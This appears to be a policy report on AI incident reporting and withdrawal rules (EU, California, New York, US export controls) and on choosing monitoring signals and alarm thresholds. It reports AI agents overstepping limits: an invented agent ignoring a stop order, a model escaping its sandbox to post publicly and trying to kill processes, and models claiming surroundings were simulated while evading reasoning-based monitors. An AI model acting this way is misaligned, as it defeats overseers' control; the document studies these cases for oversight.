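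Article 93 sets a higher bar for requesting extra safeguards than for requesting a withdrawal. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal has no such condition. The Commission would probably want an evaluation before requesting a withdrawal anyway, since it would have to show that withdrawal was necessary, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel its fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can start an evaluation after consulting a board of member states, for instance when its scientific panel raises an alert. The Office can then demand access to the model, including its source code.

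Before fining a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows faster action in urgent cases with a risk of serious damage to health or safety. In those cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

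However, the Commission can use this emergency power only if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. If a provider followed every step of the Code and its model still proved dangerous, the Commission would have to argue that leaving the danger in place breached the duty to reduce systemic risks. That argument might well succeed, but it would be awkward to make during an emergency.

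### Which European rules apply now

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls talks with providers the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where talks are not sufficient. Starting with talks is probably a better way to deal with a provider's weak testing programme than with an incident that is still causing harm.

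An amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed many of the obligations for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen applicants or banks use to assess credit (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems like these and 2028 for others.

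The delay matters because the high-risk rules include a deadline for the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm. It must then investigate and take corrective action "without delay". The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The Code has no equivalent requirement for authorities, and Article 93 permits the Commission to act but sets no deadline.

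Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, unless it tells the authorities first. This is sensible, because retraining a faulty model might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. It also gives providers another reason to keep an exact copy of each deployed version, so that they can replace a faulty one immediately and still preserve the evidence.

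Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that under the Omnibus, the AI Office now has sole supervision of AI systems built on a model from the same provider, and that it will receive serious incident reports. This should simplify matters sooner, because if a company's chatbot runs on the company's own model, one office can look at both.

### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

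California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and has stricter requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, alters or takes a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
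- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

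The deception clause is the only one in SB 53 that applies before anyone suffers harm, so it works better as an early warning than the others. Companies could easily disagree, though, about what shows a "materially increased" risk. If thieves copy a model's weights, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to report the theft unless it leads to an injury, and by then the thieves may have passed the weights on. A signatory of the EU's Code has to report the breach within five days of learning of it.

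A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause does not mention developers below the $500 million threshold, although they must also report incidents.

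The public will learn little from these reports. Nobody can obtain them through public records requests, and even the copies sent to legislators may have trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year, and the first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the consequences of the reports as unclear. The office must review the reports and may pass them to other authorities, but the law gives it no power over the model.

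### Whether SB 53 can compel a halt

SB 53 does not directly require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. This was a deliberate retreat from SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly analysis (2025) of an earlier draft of SB 53 noted that the draft, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down.

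The law could still compel a halt indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a company's framework clearly required it to withdraw a model after a certain kind of incident, California could enforce that duty. But this gives companies a legal reason to avoid such clauses. A developer is much less likely to break a promise to "review" its safeguards than a promise to withdraw the model within 48 hours. It can also drop a promise, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

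The small penalty weakens the incentive further, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Other laws may offer more leverage. California is suing OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, and several nonprofits have asked a court to halt the development of the most advanced models.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to report safety incidents. Its amended version, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives them 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, so the Act does not require developers to stop deploying a model after an incident.

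### An invented incident, day by day

Suppose a large American developer has signed the EU's Code, and a software firm has built an agent on the developer's hosted model. The agent maintains the call-routing systems of ambulance services in twelve European cities. One Sunday night in Porto, the agent is installing an update when an operator orders it to stop. The agent carries on and switches the router into test mode. Emergency calls go unanswered for 40 minutes, and a man having a heart attack dies.

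**Day 0, Sunday.** The ambulance service restores its router and disconnects the agent. The developer has no deadline because it doesn't yet know that its model was involved.

**Day 3, Wednesday.** The software firm sends the developer its logs, which show the ignored order. The developer has to decide which European deadline applies. The disruption was serious, but the service was back within the hour, so it may not have been "irreversible". If the disruption was irreversible, the first report is due on Friday, but if only the death counts, the developer has until Saturday of the following week.

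California's law does not define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that an agent that ignored one order and was then disconnected was never out of control. If this was a critical safety incident, the fact that the agent is still running in eleven other cities suggests an imminent risk of further deaths, which would trigger the 24-hour rule.

**Day 4, Thursday.** As a precaution, the developer alerts the public safety authorities in all twelve cities, which meets California's 24-hour deadline. The rule does not require the developer to disconnect the agent anywhere, although a city that receives the warning may do so itself.

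On day 5, a Friday, the developer sends its first report to the AI Office. Under "what it has done or intends to do", it could write that engineers are investigating and the model remains available, and the report would still be complete.

**Days 6 to 17.** The developer carries out the new risk assessment that the Code requires. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, perhaps by barring agents from emergency services. But it might blame the software firm for giving an agent control of a live router, and change nothing. The AI Office could open talks, begin an evaluation or, if it sees an apparent infringement, order interim measures. It has no deadline for any of these steps.

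The 15-day deadline for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services falls on day 18, a Thursday. By then, the developer has probably already notified authorities in many European countries.

The case is still open on day 33, four weeks after the developer's first report, so the developer owes the AI Office an update. It corrects the fault on day 40, and its final report is due by day 100. California's next annual summary may include an anonymized account of the incident.

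In this timeline, the developer could meet every obligation with a deadline while the agent kept running in eleven cities. Any decision to stop the agent would depend on the developer's own judgement, its customers, or an authority that chose to act. If the same incident happened after December 2027 and the routing agent counted as a high-risk system, the software firm would also have to report to the Portuguese authority, and the authority would then have seven days to take appropriate measures.

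### Powers to suspend in South Korea and China

South Korea and China have given their authorities more direct powers, although neither country's rules centre on dangerous capabilities. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to stop or correct a violation after an investigation. Disobeying the order carries a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is tiny by industry standards. A company might also be able to comply without withdrawing the model, because the order is aimed at the violation.

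Under China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. If a provider refuses to make corrections, or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

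As written, this rule is close to a complete trigger, with a signal, required actions and a decision-maker. But the signal is illegal content, which in China includes much political speech. A model that answered a question about the Tiananmen Square protests could activate the trigger more easily than one that had become unexpectedly good at hacking. The same structure could be useful elsewhere with a different signal.

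### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The United States has no federal law that specifies when a dangerous model must be taken off the market. The Commerce Department nevertheless caused Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly accessible version, Claude Fable 5, on June 12, 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company disabled all access late that evening.

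The department had sent an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. Officials can send one without first writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, but Mayer Brown described extending these controls to AI models, and to providing access to them, as unprecedented.

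The letter was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic shut the models off for all customers to make sure it complied, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The company presumably had no reliable way to check every user's nationality that evening. As a result, Americans lost access to models that the order had not forbidden them to use. The rule on employees may also have kept some of Anthropic's own engineers away from the models when the company needed to work on the government's concerns.

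Anthropic said the order cited "national security authorities", but the government had not released the text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined its legal basis. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes a "frenzied process" inside the administration before the letter went out. The government did not publish any threshold that the models had crossed, so other developers could not check whether their models had crossed it.

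About two weeks after the first letter, the department dropped the licence requirement for a list of organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Anthropic said it would restore access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added more safeguards.

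Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post on X in which Lutnick referred to the department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented by" the two models. In export control, diversion means goods or technology reaching someone who is not supposed to have them. The word "now" suggests that the new safeguards had changed the department's assessment. But the department had not set a return condition in advance, so no one, including Anthropic, could have known on June 12 what the company would have to show.

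The order worked in a single evening, a speed the Commission would struggle to match even with its new power to order interim measures. That speed would have been valuable if Mythos had really posed an immediate danger. But the government acted without a public signal, a public threshold or a return condition, so outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified cutting off every customer, most of them until July 1.

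### The voluntary framework and the argument about licensing

On June 2, ten days before the Anthropic letter, President Trump signed a much gentler executive order. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, it asks AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, and states that it does not create any mandatory licensing or clearance. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where companies and critical infrastructure operators can cooperate on software weaknesses.

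Events soon cast doubt on the word "voluntary." On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organizations vetted by the federal government. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

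That same day, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it. The paper calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* reached a similar conclusion in October.

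The argument depends on the threat behind the request. A developer may legally decline to share its model before release. But it has seen the government make a competitor's products unavailable within hours, and it cannot know in advance what would prompt another letter, so declining is a large commercial risk. If every major developer shares its models, and delays or limits a release when officials object, the government is deciding who may release what, which is the main function of a licence.

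The other side has a reasonable legal point, since the order does not require an application and no federal statute makes it illegal to release a model to Americans without approval. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without invoking an existing statute or asking Congress for a new one, and that courts would have blocked the attempt. Export control law does rest on a statute, but Anthropic complied and the department then withdrew the letter, so a court had much less reason to decide whether that law covers access to a hosted model.

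"Licensing in practice" still seems a fair description for the largest American developers, at least while another letter remains a credible threat. But the arrangement lacks some of the safeguards that make ordinary licensing tolerable, such as published criteria, a deadline for the official decision and a way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of a licensing system, "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", while noting that Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The dispute is therefore largely about the rules for using such a power, and less about whether the government should have it.

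The secrecy could also make incidents harder to discover. A developer that finds a serious weakness in a released model might want to tell the government early and ask for help. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission prefers to begin with talks. The US government has no published rule for the developer to consult, and the best-known precedent is a Friday evening order that took two models away from every customer. A cautious company might well finish the repair before telling anyone.

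## Choosing the signals to watch

The reporting deadlines in the EU's Code start on the day a provider learns that its model was involved in an incident. A developer that misses an incident will not report it, and its own triggers will not take effect, so both depend heavily on which signals it monitors.

A trigger can be based on any of six kinds of signal: confirmed harm, attempted misuse, a defeated safeguard, an agent acting outside its permissions, a capability discovered after release, and a change in the model's average behaviour. Confirmed harm is a lagging signal, which appears after the damage. The other five can be leading signals, which may appear in time to prevent harm but are harder to interpret.

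### Confirmed harm

Developers usually learn of confirmed harm from outsiders, such as the police, a newspaper or a customer who has lost files. Even when the harm is confirmed, its cause may be unclear. If thieves empty a company's database, the developer still has to find out whether they used its model and whether they could have succeeded without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) concludes that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it. With AI, one person can run a campaign that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

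Confirmed harm is also too late a signal to protect the first victim. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so a trigger based on that company's complaint could only have protected later victims.

The absence of known harm is also evidence, though weaker than it may seem. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable, but a few weeks without a major incident are evidence only against harms that someone would have noticed by then. A security hole that a model slipped into a customer's software, for example, might stay hidden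 for a year.

### Attempted misuse

Developers detect attempted misuse with classifiers (smaller models that check prompts and answers for signs of prohibited activity) and investigators who link related accounts. This can reveal attempts before any harm occurs, but the number counted depends heavily on how hard the company looks and what it includes.

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). It reported 1.45 million bans for the second half, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. An eightfold rise in six months would set off almost any trigger based on the total. However, the total includes accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or signing up from unsupported countries, and it would also rise if Anthropic got better at catching them. Users appealed 398,000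 times in the latest period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals. The share of all bans that were mistaken is still unknown, because many people never appeal.

Narrower counts are more useful than totals. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes an analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used AI to write malware. A sudden increase in that group would be worth investigating even if the total number of bans fell.

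### Defeated safeguards

A safeguard fails when someone finds a jailbreak, steals a customer's login or switches off a filter. Outside researchers report many jailbreaks, sometimes for a reward. A developer can also find them by checking conversations twice. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic described fast classifiers that would check answers as the model wrote them, and slower ones that would examine conversations afterwards. The slower system might start with a cheap model and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. A dangerous answer that the fast check let through and the slow check caught is direct evidence that the fast check failed.

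How much warning a successful jailbreak gives depends on the danger. Someone who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen still has months of laboratory work ahead, while someone who gets working malware may use it that afternoon. A jailbreak is a misleading signal when the model's answers are wrong or freely available elsewhere, because it may then add very little risk. The number of reported jailbreaks also tends to rise when a company increases its rewards for reporting them, so it is a poor measure of how weak the safeguards are.

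### Agents acting outside their permissions

An agent's actions can reveal a problem before it harms anyone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one task, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it got out of its restricted environment and submitted them to a public project on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

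OpenAI found that checking each action against a list of what the agent may do was not enough to detect this, because every step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that follows the entire session and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of those, the model's commands had stopped responding, so it tried to kill every process it could on the machine. The command timed out, so a trigger that counted only damage would not have recorded the attempt.

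Some alarms of this kind reflect badly set permissions. An agent that tries to open a locked folder may be doing what its user asked. Missed incidents are more worrying than these false alarms. Anthropic tested its new monitors on three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The monitors that relied on the models' written reasoning would have missed one incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action before it takes effect, caught such behaviour reliably. A developer should therefore be wary of any signal that depends on the agent's own explanation.

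### Capabilities discovered after release

A developer can discover new capabilities by repeating its tests on a released model, or it may hear about them from researchers and users. This can happen months before anyone exploits them. O'Brien and colleagues suggested a particularly early signal for biological weapons: someone using a model to design a harmless organism in a way that draws on the same abilities as designing a pathogen. This would show the developer what its model can do without anyone having done anything wrong.

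The same feature makes the signal easy to misread. An expert who succeeds after 500 attempts with specialised software has not shown that a novice could do it. A failed attempt is also weak evidence that others would fail, since the next person may have better tools. A capability may also be both valuable and dangerous. OpenAI's long-running model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but the persistence that suited it to such problems also led it to keep trying to get around restrictions.

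### Changes in average behaviour

Some faults show up only as a pattern across many conversations. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, then look for a mistake by the model that might explain it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and the program deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user ran the program and complained.

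The method's main attraction is that nobody has to guess the fault in advance. Using only the text of conversations, the judges also recovered known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. But if violations are rare, most unhappy users are unhappy for other reasons, even when the violation rate doubles.

Averages also move when the users change, even if the model stays the same. OpenAI gave this kind of drift as one reason its forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour were imperfect. If millions of students return to school in September, the share of answers about homework will jump. A developer can partly correct for this by running a fixed set of prompts every day and comparing the trend in those results with the trend in the live average. If only the live average moves, the users are the likelier cause.

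### Choosing between early and clear signals

The right balance between leading and lagging signals depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it. If a model becomes slightly rude, waiting for complaints does little harm and avoids many false alarms. For a cyberattack that takes three hours, or a weapon that could kill thousands, a pause triggered by confirmed harm would come too late to prevent it.

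Lagging signals can also improve the leading ones. After an incident, the developer can search its logs for signs that were visible beforehand and start watching for them. OpenAI similarly turned the failures of its long-running model into new tests, and found that improving the model's results on those tests made it behave more safely in real use.

### Who notices

Automated classifiers are the only channel that can check everything, but they work best on misuse the developer already knows about. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching uploads against a library of known images, and 13% from a classifier that recognises new ones. Developers have no comparable library for new forms of misuse.

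People are better than automated monitors at judging context, but they get tired and can review only a small sample. O'Brien and colleagues warned of "alert fatigue", in which staff who see too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from training, where human reviewers wrongly dismissed some flawed exercises that automated monitors had flagged, so those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

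Employees may know about problems that never appear in a log, such as a test that a colleague skipped. In early 2026, Anthropic expanded the channels through which staff can report breaches of its scaling policy and added an informal way to ask about possible breaches. Users are good at reporting failures that annoy them, but they won't report misuse they wanted the model's help with, such as fraud.

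Outside researchers have less reason than the developer to overlook a problem. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its own tests of the model. But researchers can't see much without access. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot that month with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR. The press is usually the last to find a problem, but it can find harms that happen far from the developer's systems. In an invented case from *Deployment corrections*, the company learned about a campaign against a small country's government when investigative journalists broke the story.

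### Signals that nobody monitors

If nobody monitors for the events that a trigger counts, the count stays at zero whether or not the system is safe.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had such a gap for eleven months. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so even an open request for help with a weapon would not have raised an alert.

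Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the gap was open. The company concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

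On the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks because the company didn't notice it until an outsider tipped them off. The company then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

Monitoring also missed incidents in evaluations. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for the rest it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter that the company began its full review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth, a January break-in, which Anthropic found in August after the evidence had gone unexamined for about seven months. The company then widened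 the search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) used this record to question Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would reveal badly misbehaving models. The criticism is fair for the period before the summer, but Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its agents. It had already acknowledged the limited coverage in April, when it listed better coverage among its hopes. Outside evaluators also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in 2026.

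Saying that a monitor covers "most" sessions is vague, and even a precise percentage can mislead. A monitor that reads 90% of sessions and flags 80% of the harmful ones it reads will find 72% of all harmful sessions, if they are equally common among the sessions it doesn't read. But people who want to avoid notice will look for the 10% it doesn't read, so the share it finds may be lower. Developers can test for gaps by sending staged harmful requests through every route into the model and checking that each one raises an alert.

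### Privacy, deleted data and customers' own systems

Some gaps exist for good reasons. Sheahan's judges read only conversations whose users allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, and a fraudster has reason to refuse. OpenAI also removed identifying details from the conversations it used to forecast GPT-5.4's behaviour. Data like this is fine for measuring an average but may be useless for noticing that one person has split a forbidden task into ten innocent-looking conversations.

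Deleting old data protects users if someone breaks in, but it also limits how far back a developer can search when it learns of a new danger. If Anthropic had deleted its evaluation transcripts after 30 days, it could not have found the January incident in August. Customers' conversations are more sensitive than a company's own tests, so developers can't simply keep everything. One compromise is to keep flagged conversations longer than the rest, although this only helps with dangers the classifiers already detect. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to its retention rules could improve its safeguards.

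The developer sees still less when the model runs on another company's computers. O'Brien and colleagues noted that monitoring may then require shared technical systems and an agreement to share data. If a bank runs a model entirely inside its own network, the developer may have to rely on the bank to report problems, and the contract should specify which problems to report and how soon. If the weights are published, the developer may have no contract and no customer to ask.

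Even when the developer hosts an agent, the agent often works on the customer's machines. The developer can see the commands the agent sends and the replies it gets, but may not know that a command wiped a backup overnight.

### Signals for an invented coding agent

Suppose a company runs a hosted coding agent for 3,000 software firms. The agent edits code, runs commands on the customers' machines and, with a person's approval, puts new code into service. The company could watch seven signals:

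- A customer reports that the agent destroyed data or opened a security hole, and the logs confirm it. This comes late, but it covers failures that nobody built a detector for.
- The agent tries to do something that a user or the system has refused, judged over the whole session. Failed attempts count, because the next one might succeed.
- Staff reproduce a reported trick for getting past the malware filter. Reproducing it weeds out false reports, and the company may still be ahead of most attackers.
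- An account has the agent probe computers that its owner cannot show permission to test. Professional security testers do the same work legitimately, so the missing permission is a better signal than the probing.
- The agent's score jumps on a fixed set of hacking tasks, which the company repeats every month and whenever it adds a tool. A new tool can make the agent more dangerous even if the model stays the same.
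- Customers undo a growing share of the agent's changes within a day, compared with earlier months on similar tasks. This may reveal a fault that no one thought to test for.
- The share of sessions without a monitoring record rises. The company can no longer trust a low count from its automated monitors if they are missing more of what the agent does.

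## Setting the threshold at which a signal counts

After choosing its signals, a company has to decide how high a count, or how serious an event, should make it act. If the threshold is too low, staff will chase false alarms until they stop trusting the alarms, while a threshold that is too high can let the model do damage for weeks before anyone has to respond. The company can use fairly simple statistics to estimate in advance how well a threshold will work, at least for events that are common enough to count.

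Suppose a company hosts an assistant that holds 100 million conversations a day and can change files in its users' accounts. The company worries that the assistant will do things its users have forbidden, help criminals write malware, or destroy customers' data.

### What a clean sample rules out

If reviewers read 10,000 conversations picked at random from one day and find no forbidden actions, the result puts an upper limit on how often the assistant takes such actions but doesn't show that it never does. If the assistant takes a forbidden action in a share p of conversations, the chance that all 10,000 are clean is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, which is the 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the sample size is a quick way to estimate this bound. At 100 million conversations a day, it still allows for about 30,000 conversations with forbidden actions daily.

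Halving the bound requires doubling the sample. To show that fewer than 100 forbidden actions occur a day, the company would have to review 3 million conversations and find no violations, or 3.75 million if its reviewers notice only 80% of violations. No human team can read that many, so software has to do most of the reading.

Developers can learn more from a clean sample by using the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, which fits a straight line through the ten highest failure probabilities on a transformed scale and extends it to larger numbers of queries. When they forecast the risk from the worst query in a deployment, they underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An underestimate is the worse mistake because it makes the deployment look safer than it is. But a line through ten points can move a lot when the test queries change, so developers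 should leave a wide margin around any threshold based on this method.

### Why most alerts can be false

The company runs an automated detector over every conversation to look for malware. The detector catches 90% of real attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If 1 in 10,000 of the company's 100 million daily conversations is a real attempt, the detector catches 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts each day. It also flags about a million harmless conversations, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are correct.

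A detector's precision is the share of its alerts that are real. If b is the proportion of cases that are real, s the proportion of real cases the detector catches, and f the proportion of harmless cases it flags, then precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). When b is tiny, false alerts can far outnumber true ones even if f is small.

Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one about 88% of the time. At a setting meant to catch 80% of attacks, with attacks making up 2% of sessions, it raises about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks make up 0.1% of sessions, only 1 alert in 250 is correct. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. At the 2% attack rate, it is 11.7% when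 the harmless sessions are ordinary and 3.9% when they are all chosen to be difficult. Buyers therefore learn very little from a vendor's precision figure unless the vendor also describes the traffic behind it.

A detector that is nearly always right in tests can give mostly false alerts in deployment if failures are much rarer there. In the experiments in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the agents' runs were failures, so nearly every alert was correct. If only 1% of runs failed, about 6% of the alerts from the paper's combined detector would be correct. The paper recommends choosing the detector's setting based on how many alerts the staff can handle.

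A threshold on the total number of alerts would also work badly for the hypothetical company. If real malware attempts doubled overnight, the daily total would rise from about 1,009,000 alerts to about 1,018,000. That is an increase of less than 1%, which an ordinary change in what people talk about could easily hide.

One remedy is to run a second detector on everything the first one flags. If the second also catches 90% of real attempts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 18,000 alerts a day remain, of which about 45% are correct. However, the two detectors together miss 19% of real attempts, compared with 10% for the first alone. In practice their mistakes are probably not independent, since a security student's homework may trigger both.

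Another remedy is to check only where real cases are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decision points. In its worked example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. When the defence intervenes, it is right 47.6% of the time if 1% of interactions are attacks, and by the same formula only about 8% of the time if 0.1% are. The malware company could run its strictest detector only on conversations in which the assistant writes code that runs on other people's machines.

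### Counting incidents by the week

Destroyed data is easier to confirm, because customers complain and staff can check the logs. Suppose the company normally confirms an average of 5 such incidents a week. Some weeks will have 2 and others 8 even if nothing has changed. If the incidents are independent and their average rate is constant, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k incidents in a week is 5ᵏe⁻⁵/k!.

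Adding up these chances for 11 or more incidents gives about 1.4%, so an alarm at 11 fires falsely in about 1.4% of weeks. Over 52 weeks, there is roughly an even chance of at least one false alarm. If the true rate doubles to 10 a week, each week has about a 42% chance of reaching 11, and the company takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.42, or about 2.4 weeks, to notice. By then, the assistant has caused about 12 more incidents than usual.

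Moving the alarm trades false alarms against detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm:

| Alarm at | Weeks with a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average time to catch a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 incidents | 6.8% | 97% | 1.5 weeks |
| 11 incidents | 1.4% | 51% | 2.4 weeks |
| 12 incidents | 0.5% | 25% | 3.3 weeks |
| 14 incidents | 0.07% | 4% | 7.4 weeks |

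The right row depends on how much harm a false alarm causes and how much harm a slow response allows.

These figures also rest on assumptions that often fail for AI services. When someone posts a new trick online, a dozen people may use it that weekend, so incidents come in clusters. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring should treat a deployed model's interactions as dependent on one another, because users adapt to earlier answers and developers keep changing the system. If clustering raises the variance of the weekly count from 5 to 10, then under one common model of clustered counts the alarm at 11 fires falsely in about 6% of weeks, or about three times a year.

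Growth in use also causes false alarms. If a fifth more people use the assistant, 6 incidents a week become normal, and an alarm set at 11 goes off falsely in about 4% of weeks. The company should therefore set its threshold per million conversations. It should also recalculate the normal level whenever it changes how it finds incidents.

### Adding up the evidence with Wald's test

An alarm based on each week's count alone ignores evidence from earlier weeks. If the assistant destroyed data 10 times every week for three months, an alarm with a weekly threshold of 11 would never fire, even though such a run would be almost impossible at the normal rate.

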